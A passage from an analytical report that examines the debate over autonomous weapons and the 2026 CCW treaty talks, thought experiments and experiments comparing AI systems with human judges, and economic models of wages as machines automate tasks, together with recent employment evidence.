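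If a later model makes only one wrongful attack, an opponent whose only objection was inaccuracy has to accept the weapon, provided that nothing else has changed. An opponent who also objects in principle can concede the improvement and still oppose the weapon. Human Rights Watch, for example, has argued both that these weapons could not reliably distinguish civilians and that they would cross a moral threshold. Similarly, anyone who defends these weapons because they save lives should oppose a model that increases deaths.

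There is little public evidence about whether current weapons attack the wrong person more or less often than soldiers would. In 2018 the ICRC described the autonomous weapons then in use as mostly defences against incoming missiles, shells and rockets, along with some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. As far as it knew, armed sentry systems still needed a person's authorisation to fire. Armies have since used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and the ICRC (2026) warns that limits on where and against what armies may use autonomous weapons are loosening. But use in war does not by itself show how often a weapon attacks the wrong person, or how often soldiers would have done so in the same place.

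The ICRC said in 2018 that claims that autonomous weapons would reduce risk to civilians were contentious because they lacked supporting evidence. It also thought it highly doubtful that anyone could program a weapon to identify enemy combatants, since the same person may be fighting one minute and surrendering the next. AI has improved enormously since then, so that judgment needs new evidence. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC still finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It bases this view on the situations that arise in combat and gives no error rates. For weapons that target people, the public record therefore doesn't establish that r₂ is below r₁, which Simpson and Müller's argument requires.

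In any case, autonomous weapons vary too much for a single verdict. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea needs far less judgment than one that searches for fighters in a town, and could meet the condition years earlier.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. According to a UN transcript, the convention's expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026, containing draft elements for a set of rules. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped that a review conference in November would order formal negotiations.

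At a UN arms conference, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons on 21 November, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

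The proposed rules would not ban every autonomous weapon, and the ICRC (2026) says it does not aim for such a ban. The table compares three provisions from the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) with a ban that the ICRC proposed in August 2026. The *Rolling text* is a working draft dated 18 December, which the group has since replaced.

| Provision | Effect on a weapon that performed perfectly |
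|---|---|
| No use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires | Would allow it |
| Human judgement and control, to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with the law | Would still apply, but its stated purpose would be easier to meet |
| Responsibility stays with states and people, never machines | Would allow it, and people would remain responsible |
| ICRC proposal: no weapons that target people | Would ban it if it targeted people |

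The draft therefore rests mainly on contingent objections. Even its requirement for human control is a means of complying with the law. Türkiye wants to keep that requirement weak. According to another UN transcript, it told the expert group that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control. The rule on responsibility applies however well a weapon performs, but it only determines who must answer for the weapon and does not forbid any. It would answer Sparrow's question in law but leave open whether the person a court holds responsible is also morally to blame.

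The ICRC wants negotiators to add the ban on targeting people, which was missing from the expert group's July 2026 draft. An earlier appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president, which *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes, called machine targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". That wording expresses an in-principle objection, but the reasons in the ICRC's August paper are mostly about risk. The ICRC fears that the weapons would attack civilians and people who are wounded or surrendering, that police forces would use them where the law permits force only as a last resort, and that criminals or terrorists would acquire them.

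Better performance would not remove all of these risks. If a weapon could reliably spare surrendering soldiers, a government worried only about them would have reason to lift the ban. But greater accuracy would also make the weapon more useful to terrorists, so a government worried about terrorism would have no reason to lift it.

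## AI judges in thought experiments and in experiments

Lawyers, too, have asked whether a machine should make serious decisions if it could make them well. Some assume a machine that judges at least as well as people and argue that we would have to accept it. Others have given language models the same cases as real judges and compared the answers. The models did impressively, but the experiments measured only some of the abilities assumed in the arguments.

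### Volokh's opinion-writing competition

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, asked what we should do if software regularly won opinion-writing competitions against human judges. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters in a judge is the quality of the opinions, not the method that produces them.
2. Software needs to do only as well as the average person it would replace.
3. The best measure of a legal opinion is how often it persuades expert readers who do not know who wrote it.
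4. The software persuades such readers at least as often as human judges do.
5. It is secure against hacking and other tampering.
6. Therefore, we should in principle accept it as a judge.

The ability premises are that an AI judge can persuade readers and resist tampering. To check the premise about persuasion, Volokh proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average members of a profession do the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results blind. To test an AI judge, the panel might consist of retired judges, who would each say whether an opinion had convinced them that its result was right. Volokh measures persuasion rather than correctness because experts often disagree about the correct answer.

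Software that can write a persuasive brief for either side could act as a judge if it could also compare how persuasive its opinions are. It would write the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then choose the result with the most persuasive opinion. It doesn't matter to Volokh whether the program applies legal rules step by step or generates millions of opinions and compares them with past cases, so long as the panel finds its opinions persuasive.

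The conclusion follows from the premises and applies even to the US Supreme Court, though Volokh thinks AI justices there would first require a constitutional amendment. But the argument is not evidence that such software exists. Volokh says a program that fails the test in an important area isn't ready and might never be. The competition also covers only questions of law. Working out which witness is lying takes different skills, so Volokh proposes a separate test that uses recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know what really happened.

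Persuasion could become a worse measure as software improves. Suppose a competent writer could persuade 60% of the panel to decide for a tenant, or 30% to decide for the landlord. The difference is some evidence of who has the better case. If a brilliant writer could persuade 97% to decide for the tenant, or 95% to decide for the landlord, the panel's agreement would mostly reflect the writing. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders, but those persuaders were human. It would be safer to show the panel the best opinion for each side before it votes.

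Volokh would promote the software in stages, as a law firm promotes an associate. It would first draft opinions for judges, and could decide cases alone once judges almost never needed to revise its drafts. He wisely also requires it to pass the blind competition, since judges might leave drafts unrevised only because they had stopped checking them.

### Kieffaber's Judge.AI

The hypothetical in Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* assumes much more. In 2030, a new democratic republic has human legislators but no human judges. A state-run language model called Judge.AI applies the statutes with perfect neutrality and accuracy. Kieffaber tells readers, "Don't fight the hypothetical, assume it works." Citizens can describe something they plan to do and find out whether it is legal. If the government later prosecutes them for it, the ruling will match the answer they got.

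The argument is aimed at textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute and not what they think its authors intended or what seems fair:

1. The only aim of textualism is to make the law predictable.
2. Judge.AI would make the law more predictable than any other system does.
3. Therefore, textualists must welcome Judge.AI.

If we assume the machine works, the argument can show what textualists are committed to, but nothing about AI. The premise most open to dispute is then the one about textualism's aim. Kieffaber acknowledges that textualists also appeal to democracy and legitimacy, but argues that these are ultimately appeals to predictability. However good AI became, a textualist could still answer that courts should follow a statute's words because elected legislators voted for them, and that citizens are entitled to a human judge.

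The thought experiment also assumes more ability than its conclusion needs. Suppose Judge.AI wrongly read a ban on vehicles in parks as covering wheelchairs. If it gave the same wrong answer before and after the act, wheelchair users could still predict what the court would do. Predictability therefore requires consistency but not accuracy. Consistency is still demanding, because the machine would have to give the same answer to a citizen describing a plan and to a prosecutor later describing the act in different words.

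### An objection to perfect AI judges

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if nobody could tell their opinions from those of good human judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows physics so well that it can predict every ink mark a judge will make, and a "syntax monster" that predicts the same opinion, word for word, from statistical patterns in earlier texts.

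Suppose either creature takes over the court and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian's honest answer is about the positions of particles, and the monster's is about patterns of letters. Neither answer even tries to justify the payment. The objection to AI judges has the same form:

1. A valid legal decision must rest on reasons that at least attempt to justify it.
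2. An AI system's decisions rest on statistical correlations, and perhaps on inferences about causes.
3. Correlations and causes do not attempt to justify anything.
4. Therefore, an AI system can't make valid legal decisions, however good its opinions are.

Volokh accepts an AI judge whose stated reasons support its decision, whether or not it reached the decision for those reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such reasons only justify the decision afterwards. In many cases several outcomes are defensible, and the chosen one is right partly because it came from weighing reasons. A human judge who reviewed the decision afresh might supply that weighing, but then the AI's decision would be redundant.

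This is an in-principle objection, since better performance wouldn't remove it, but it depends on how the machine works. Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits it to systems that continue today's data-driven approach. Even for those, the premise about correlations is open to doubt. A model learns from statistical patterns in text, but that doesn't show what it bases its decisions on.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a similar distinction in defence of human judges, arguing that their decisions are more than the firing of neurons because normative reasoning emerges from the neurons at a higher level. A defender of AI judges can say that weighing a precedent likewise emerges from a model's calculations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the comparison, claiming that an algorithm, unlike a mind, is reducible to the electrical activity beneath it. The objection depends on this claim, which is contestable.

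Experiments can show whether a model's decisions change when the legal reasons change. They can't fully answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because the syntax monster's decisions would change in the same way. But they are the right kind of evidence for Volokh, who cares only about the output.

### Giving models and judges the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given the same case to 31 US federal judges and published the results in 2016. The case had four versions, which varied by whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

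Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while judges had shown the opposite one. Posner and Saran tried various prompts, but none made the model decide more like the judges. They called GPT-4o a formalist judge, one that applies legal rules strictly. The experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, so it can't measure the judges' tendencies very precisely.

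Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a newer model and a more technical question. A driver had given a friend a lift, and the friend was injured in an accident in either Kansas or Nebraska. The participants, acting as judges in Wyoming or South Dakota, had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were and whether the participant had to apply a fixed rule, such as using the law of the place where the accident happened, or a more flexible standard, such as using the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. According to Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time and 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

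With only two possible answers, a coin toss would have been right about half the time. The judges' score therefore looks terrible if their task was to find the answer the law required, but less bad if some of them chose the law that led to a fairer result. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but they warned that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Discretion can't be the whole explanation, because judges also departed from the fixed rule, though less often than from the standard, a difference that was not statistically significant.

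Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more widely, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. The formalism in the other experiments may therefore result partly from how researchers set the task.

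Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents had little effect. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than people. The three models were old by the end of 2026, but GPT-5, which was newer than all of them, was no less formalist, so there is little sign that rigidity disappears as models improve.

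Whether these results favour AI judges depends on whether judges should apply rules exactly or soften harsh ones. There is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the rules more exactly than the judges did in one kind of case, but someone who wants judges to soften harsh rules can treat that result as a reason to keep people. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner compared the models with rule-bound law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

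A perfect score for legal correctness also doesn't mean that GPT-5 would win Volokh's competition. His panel would consist of experienced judges, and in *Silicon Formalism* about half of such judges' decisions went against the law. The panel might find an opinion unpersuasive because it applied the law too strictly.

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a blind comparison that is the closest thing to Volokh's competition. Contract law professors compared answers to common hypothetical questions and preferred the AI's answer to a fellow professor's about 75% of the time. They rated 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful, compared with about 12% of the professors' answers. This is good evidence that models can persuade legal experts, but answering a question about contracts is easier than writing an opinion that resolves a contested appeal.

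### Evidence, wording and parties who want to win

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the facts. A trial judge often has to establish them by deciding whether a witness is lying or whether two accounts can both be true. Volokh thought that software for this might be much harder to build than software that writes opinions. He also thought it might have advantages, since people are poor at spotting lies and easily lose track of days of testimony. GPT-5's score and the 50,000 decisions are not evidence for either view, because nobody in those experiments had to judge a witness.

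The models' consistency is also limited, because different models could give opposite advice. Katz and Zamir found that the models they tested varied much less than people did. But Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised people whether to break a contract. In each case, a more profitable offer had come along, and the other party could receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time. A court that used either model would be predictable, but switching to another company's model could reverse the advice.

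The wording of a question can also matter. Several American judges and scholars have asked language models what words in contracts and statutes mean. In an insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for this work and identify two gaps in the argument for using them.

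Small changes to a prompt or system can reverse the answer, which creates a reliability gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined examples from supporters of the practice and found many of the results brittle and arbitrary. There is also an epistemic gap, because a reliable method may still measure the wrong thing. Asking an enormous number of people to guess the sun's temperature would produce a very stable estimate, but it would measure only what those people believe. A model's stable answer about "landscaping" is useful only if it matches how the relevant community uses the word.

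Other evidence is mixed. Ho and Martin cite an experiment in which models did about as well as judges at predicting the consensus on what a phrase ordinarily means, and other research in which models' answers were extremely sensitive to the exact prompt. Both findings could be right, because a model might match the consensus on average over many prompts and still give a litigant a different answer depending on which prompt the judge typed. Kieffaber's argument would then fail for that model, because a citizen and a prosecutor would rarely type the same prompt.

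Researchers can measure the reliability gap by asking a model the same question in hundreds of ways, and a better model might close the gap. They can also compare a model's readings with surveys of ordinary speakers. But Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that a model's interpretation, however persuasive, differs in kind from a person's. They allow that someone might bridge this difference, so their objection is less absolute than Ebrahimi Afrouzi's.

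Their criticism of persuasion applies directly to Volokh. A computer program is valuable for what it does, so a programmer can test it by running it, but there is no similar check on a legal opinion. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a US government agency had adequately answered objections to its repeal of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the model searched the 88,800 comments the agency had received, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a useful memorandum with citations. They discovered only by inspecting its steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search, so it might have missed an important objection. A panel that read only the memorandum could have found it persuasive without knowing this.

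Real litigants would also try to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. Ho and Martin had a model answer questions from a real court hearing about TikTok, and it did impressively on the genuine questions. But when a question included a false account of what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted it and reasoned from it. A lawyer could plant such an error on purpose. Volokh thought one of the main practical dangers was that people would exploit unexpected glitches, which is why his conclusion requires security. An experiment that changes how sympathetic a defendant seems tests only one mild kind of manipulation.

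### An AI arbitrator for sale

In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus.ai, a commercial system for arbitration, in which the parties agree to have a dispute settled outside the courts. They say it "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now" and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Gandall was chief executive of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind the system, and McLaren was its chief technology officer. Kieffaber wrote the Judge.AI hypothetical.

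According to Gandall and colleagues, critics of the hypothetical had mainly objected that such a machine would never work. They replied that a proper refutation required building one, and that Gandall and McLaren had done so. Building a machine is a better answer than telling critics to accept the hypothetical, but only if the machine has the abilities the hypothetical assumes.

The evidence is a set of opinions the system wrote on 100 hypothetical disputes. Graders found no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These results are welcome, but they don't compare the system with a human arbitrator, and an opinion can cite only real sources and answer every question yet still decide for the wrong party. The sample is also small enough that, even if the disputes had been randomly drawn from real ones, finding no hallucinations would be compatible with a true rate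 of about 3%. And because the disputes were invented, nobody with money at stake was trying to mislead the system.

The claim's "right now" also means roughly January 2025, the date the paper gives for its authors' last visit to the product's website. Models have improved greatly since, and a current version of Arbitrus.ai might be as good as a human arbitrator even if the original was not. Someone would have to test it to find out. A good result would not show that other products, such as the American Arbitration Association's arbitration platform, are as good.

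In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a dispute worth less than $75,000, and say that Arbitrus.ai could do the work for about half. This saving is much smaller than the advertised price suggests, although the $10,500 excludes lawyers' and administrative fees.

The Judge.AI hypothetical adds nothing to this evidence, because it assumes a working machine. Using it to support Arbitrus.ai would be a plain case of the foreshortened conditional that Nordmann described. Arbitrus.ai also lacked the feature that made Judge.AI attractive, which was telling people in advance how it would rule. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that it did not do this, partly because giving one party such advice might breach the legal ban on partial arbitrators. So Kieffaber's argument would give even a textualist who accepted every step of it no reason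 to buy Arbitrus.ai.

Arbitration is still a sensible place to look for better evidence. Volokh suggested that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results before any company sold an AI arbitrator to the public. To support the claim that AI decides as well as people do, human arbitrators should decide the same cases, and the graders should not know which decisions came from the machine.

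### What courts were doing in late 2026

Courts were mostly adopting AI as an assistant. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, said that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, the government had already announced a trial of assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify criminal cases ready for trial. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026) reports that India was testing a research assistant for judges and had developed software for dictating judgments. South Korea's Supreme Court was spending more than $7 million on its own language model for sentencing.

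In some countries, courts began using AI before the rules for it were ready. One South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile a set of car payments while the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft, according to Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. In the United States, the judiciary was close to shelving a project to write rules for the AI age, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

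Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 American federal judges. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. About 20% formally banned AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. In July 2025, the courts' administrators had issued interim guidance cautioning judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

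Keeping a human judge in charge avoids the question of whether a machine may decide cases, but it doesn't prevent errors unless the judge checks the work. Two federal judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to draft orders that contained hallucinations. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them.

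## Wages when machines can do some work or all of it

A judge who lets an AI system draft opinions can decide more cases, which makes an hour of the judge's time more valuable. If the system could also decide the cases, a court free to choose would pay a judge no more than the system cost. In economists' models of whole economies, machines that do part of the work can likewise raise wages, but once machines can do all of it, workers can earn no more than the cost of a machine doing the same job.

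### An economy with ten tasks

Suppose a unit of output needs one hour's work on each of ten tasks, and 100 people work an hour each. They make 10 units, so the wage is 0.1 units an hour. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at negligible cost. Everyone moves to the tenth task, the same 100 hours yield 100 units, and the wage rises to 1 unit an hour. Then a new machine can do an hour's work on the tenth task for 0.05 units. No employer will pay a person more than that for the same work, so the wage can be at most 0.05 units an hour.

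| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Hourly wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Nine | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Ten | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The wage rises tenfold, then falls to half its starting level. It can fall below the original 0.1 an hour only if the machines have made something else scarce, because otherwise workers could ignore the machines, do all ten tasks by hand and still earn 0.1. The last row of the table therefore assumes that each unit of output also needs a plot of land, and that there are 1,000 plots.

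While people make only 10 or 100 units, most plots are empty and land is free. Once machines can do everything, producers want every plot and bid the rent up to 0.95 units per plot, which is what remains after paying 0.05 for the tenth task. Landowners then collect 950 of the 1,000 units. Ten people who made a unit by hand would have to pay the same rent, leaving them 0.005 units each, so they do better by competing with the machine.

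The example makes three other assumptions that matter as much. One is that every task is indispensable. If ten hours' work on any mixture of tasks produced a unit of output, automating nine tasks would not make people more valuable at the tenth, because producers could skip that task. In that case, with land scarce, the wage would fall almost to zero as soon as machines could do a single task at negligible cost.

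The argument also depends on there being enough machines. If there is only enough computing power for 50 hours of machine work on the tenth task, people and machines together make 150 units. Each hour on that task is still worth a whole unit, so the machines' owners can charge 1 for it and the wage stays at 1. The wage falls only when there are enough machines to fill all the plots. The price of hiring a machine limits a worker's pay, and that price can be far above the cost of running the machine.

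Finally, the example assumes that everyone can do the tenth task. Suppose instead that ten people specialise in each task and can't switch. When machines take over nine tasks, output stays at 10 units because only ten people can do the tenth. Those ten earn 1 unit each, and the other 90 earn nothing. The average wage across all 100 people is still 0.1 units.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs, and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Their model also assumes competitive markets and identical workers. Tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for another. The ten-task example goes further and allows no replacement at all.

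Unlike the machines in the example, those in this model use up capital that people must first save and build, so wages can collapse before machines can do everything. If the tasks left to people are too few to keep everyone busy, some people have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, where their work is worth only as much as a machine's. With equal amounts of capital and labour, that happens once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at 10/11, or about 91%. In one illustration with that much capital, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

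Full automation brings the wage back to what it would be with no automation. Korinek and Suh assume that machines already do 61% of tasks, so their starting values imply a fall of about 64% from today's wage. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the wage ends up even lower.

They simulated four scenarios, using a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

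| Scenario | What machines can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with some always left | Output and wages grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

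Wages recover in the last scenario because people keep saving, and capital eventually becomes so plentiful that the tasks only people can do are scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes these scenarios as a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which wages may decline "even if full automation is never reached". A collapse that lasts however much people save requires full automation, but partial automation can cause a temporary collapse if it happens fast enough.

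In Korinek and Suh's formula for the long run, with their parameter values, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year. If the share shrinks faster than that, wage growth slows, and above 18% a year wages collapse. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume a return on capital high enough for the economy to grow by 18% a year.

The model also leaves out other improvements in technology. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate research as well, productivity gains raise wages again, even if machines do all the work. So even if we assume fully human-level AI, we can't safely conclude that full automation lowers wages.

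### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines where an economy ends up under two premises. The first is that AGI arrives, in the sense that a finite amount of computing power can do any work people do. The second is that computing power grows without limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. The executives who announced its arrival in 2026 did not define it that way.

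In the long run, the wage for a skill can't exceed

W = A × c,

where c is the computing power needed to do an hour of that work and A is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce. If someone's work takes 100 units of computing power to replicate, employing that person frees 100 units for other uses, and an employer will pay up to the value of those uses. Because A settles at a constant, wages stop growing. Output keeps growing with computing power, so workers' share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

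AGI doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. Restrepo proves that their total pay can't end up below its pre-AGI level. The argument is the same one that applied to the workers with free land, who could always go back to producing by hand. The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, although Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Individual workers can lose either way, because the result covers only total pay.

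The premise about computing power is far from true. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform 10²¹. Using the lower estimate for the brain, that is enough to match 100,000 brains. The 10²¹ figure comes from a 2023 source and is out of date, but even a thousandfold increase would match only 100 million. The comparison is rough, since a machine may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

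Assuming AGI means assuming that machines can do even work that seems to need a human. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for an AI therapist's lack of human touch, because few people would insist on a human if they could have a tireless team of superhuman experts. That is plausible for patients who want to get better, but less so for someone who wants a human priest, since no improvement makes a machine human. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", and in their model enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

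Restrepo also separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. In the paper, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay with people because hiring them costs less than using a machine. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo "argues" that "most human work won't be automated", though it also quoted the more cautious sentence. The possibility is also less comforting than Fortune's version suggests, because anyone left with such work earns less than the machine would cost.

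How wages change on the way to full automation depends on whether chips or capable AI is scarce. If AI can do the work but there are too few chips, firms automate gradually and total pay rises throughout. If chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, each advance can suddenly cut one group's pay, while workers whose tasks machines still can't do temporarily earn more.

### Employment in exposed occupations

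Forecasts of AI's economic effects over the next few years differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

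The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left their employment in the most exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025.

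Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell where people use AI to do tasks for them and held steady or rose where they use it to help with their own work, much as the models predict.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused these patterns. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also depend heavily on the statistical method.

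Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI, which isn't possible with the American data. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

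Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But relative to their own past levels, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use employed just as many young workers as workplaces that did not. If chatbots were replacing young workers, the fall should have been larger where people used them.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the American gap, though it doesn't rule out others. Comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any effect that both groups share. For example, non-adopters may hire fewer juniors because they expect to adopt AI soon, or lose business to competitors that use it. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so they can't explain why the American gap widened in 2025 and 2026.

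Other work from 2026 is similarly mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker, who analysed US Census Bureau data and found broadly the same patterns by age and industry. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Yotzov and colleagues, who found that many firms had adopted AI but few perceived much effect on employment or revenue per worker.

Work is changing more than pay. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid jobs where chatbots are more useful. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These users resemble the people who move to the tenth task. But too few users switched to affect average earnings, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

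### Why national totals can't settle it

American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Revised figures in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, put the rise at 2.4%. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income, while corporate profits took a record share. By the bureau's own measure, workers received 52.7% of output as pay, the lowest share since its records began in 1947.

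Productivity rises in both automated rows of the ten-task table, so we can't tell from its growth whether wages are heading up or down. These figures therefore don't show that we are at the start of the last row, where output soars and workers' share collapses. Productivity growth has also been close to its long-run rate, at 2.3% a year since late 2019 compared with 2.2% a year since 1947.

Workers' share of income was falling long before language models, so its fall doesn't by itself show that machines can do everything, even though in the example it falls only then. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the share was 63.9% at the start of 2000. *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice* (Hyatt, 2026) notes that researchers have proposed causes including the decline of unions, the rise of China and technology. Workers' share can also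 fall while their pay rises. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the share falls slightly as pay rises, and real hourly pay rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Averages can also hide large losses. When 90 of the 100 workers in the example couldn't switch tasks, total output, total pay and workers' share didn't change, but total hours would have fallen by 90%. Hours are therefore a better warning of mass displacement. American hours rose by 0.2% over the year, which is evidence against large-scale displacement so far but is weak evidence about a group as small as young workers in exposed jobs.

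To find out which regime applies, economists would need to know what workers do after machines take over their tasks, and what the machines cost to hire. If the workers move to tasks that machines can't do and earn more, the economy resembles the one with nine automated tasks. If they keep doing the same tasks and their pay falls with the price of a machine, it resembles the one with ten. Both can happen at once in different occupations.

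### Which policies need full automation

The case for retraining is limitation-dependent because retraining works only while machines can't do everything. Teaching the 90 displaced workers the tenth task would raise output from 10 units to 100 and give each of them a wage of 1. Once machines can do the tenth task for 0.05, a worker with the same training can earn at most 0.05 an hour from it. A government that pays for retraining is therefore betting that the new job will last long enough to repay the cost.

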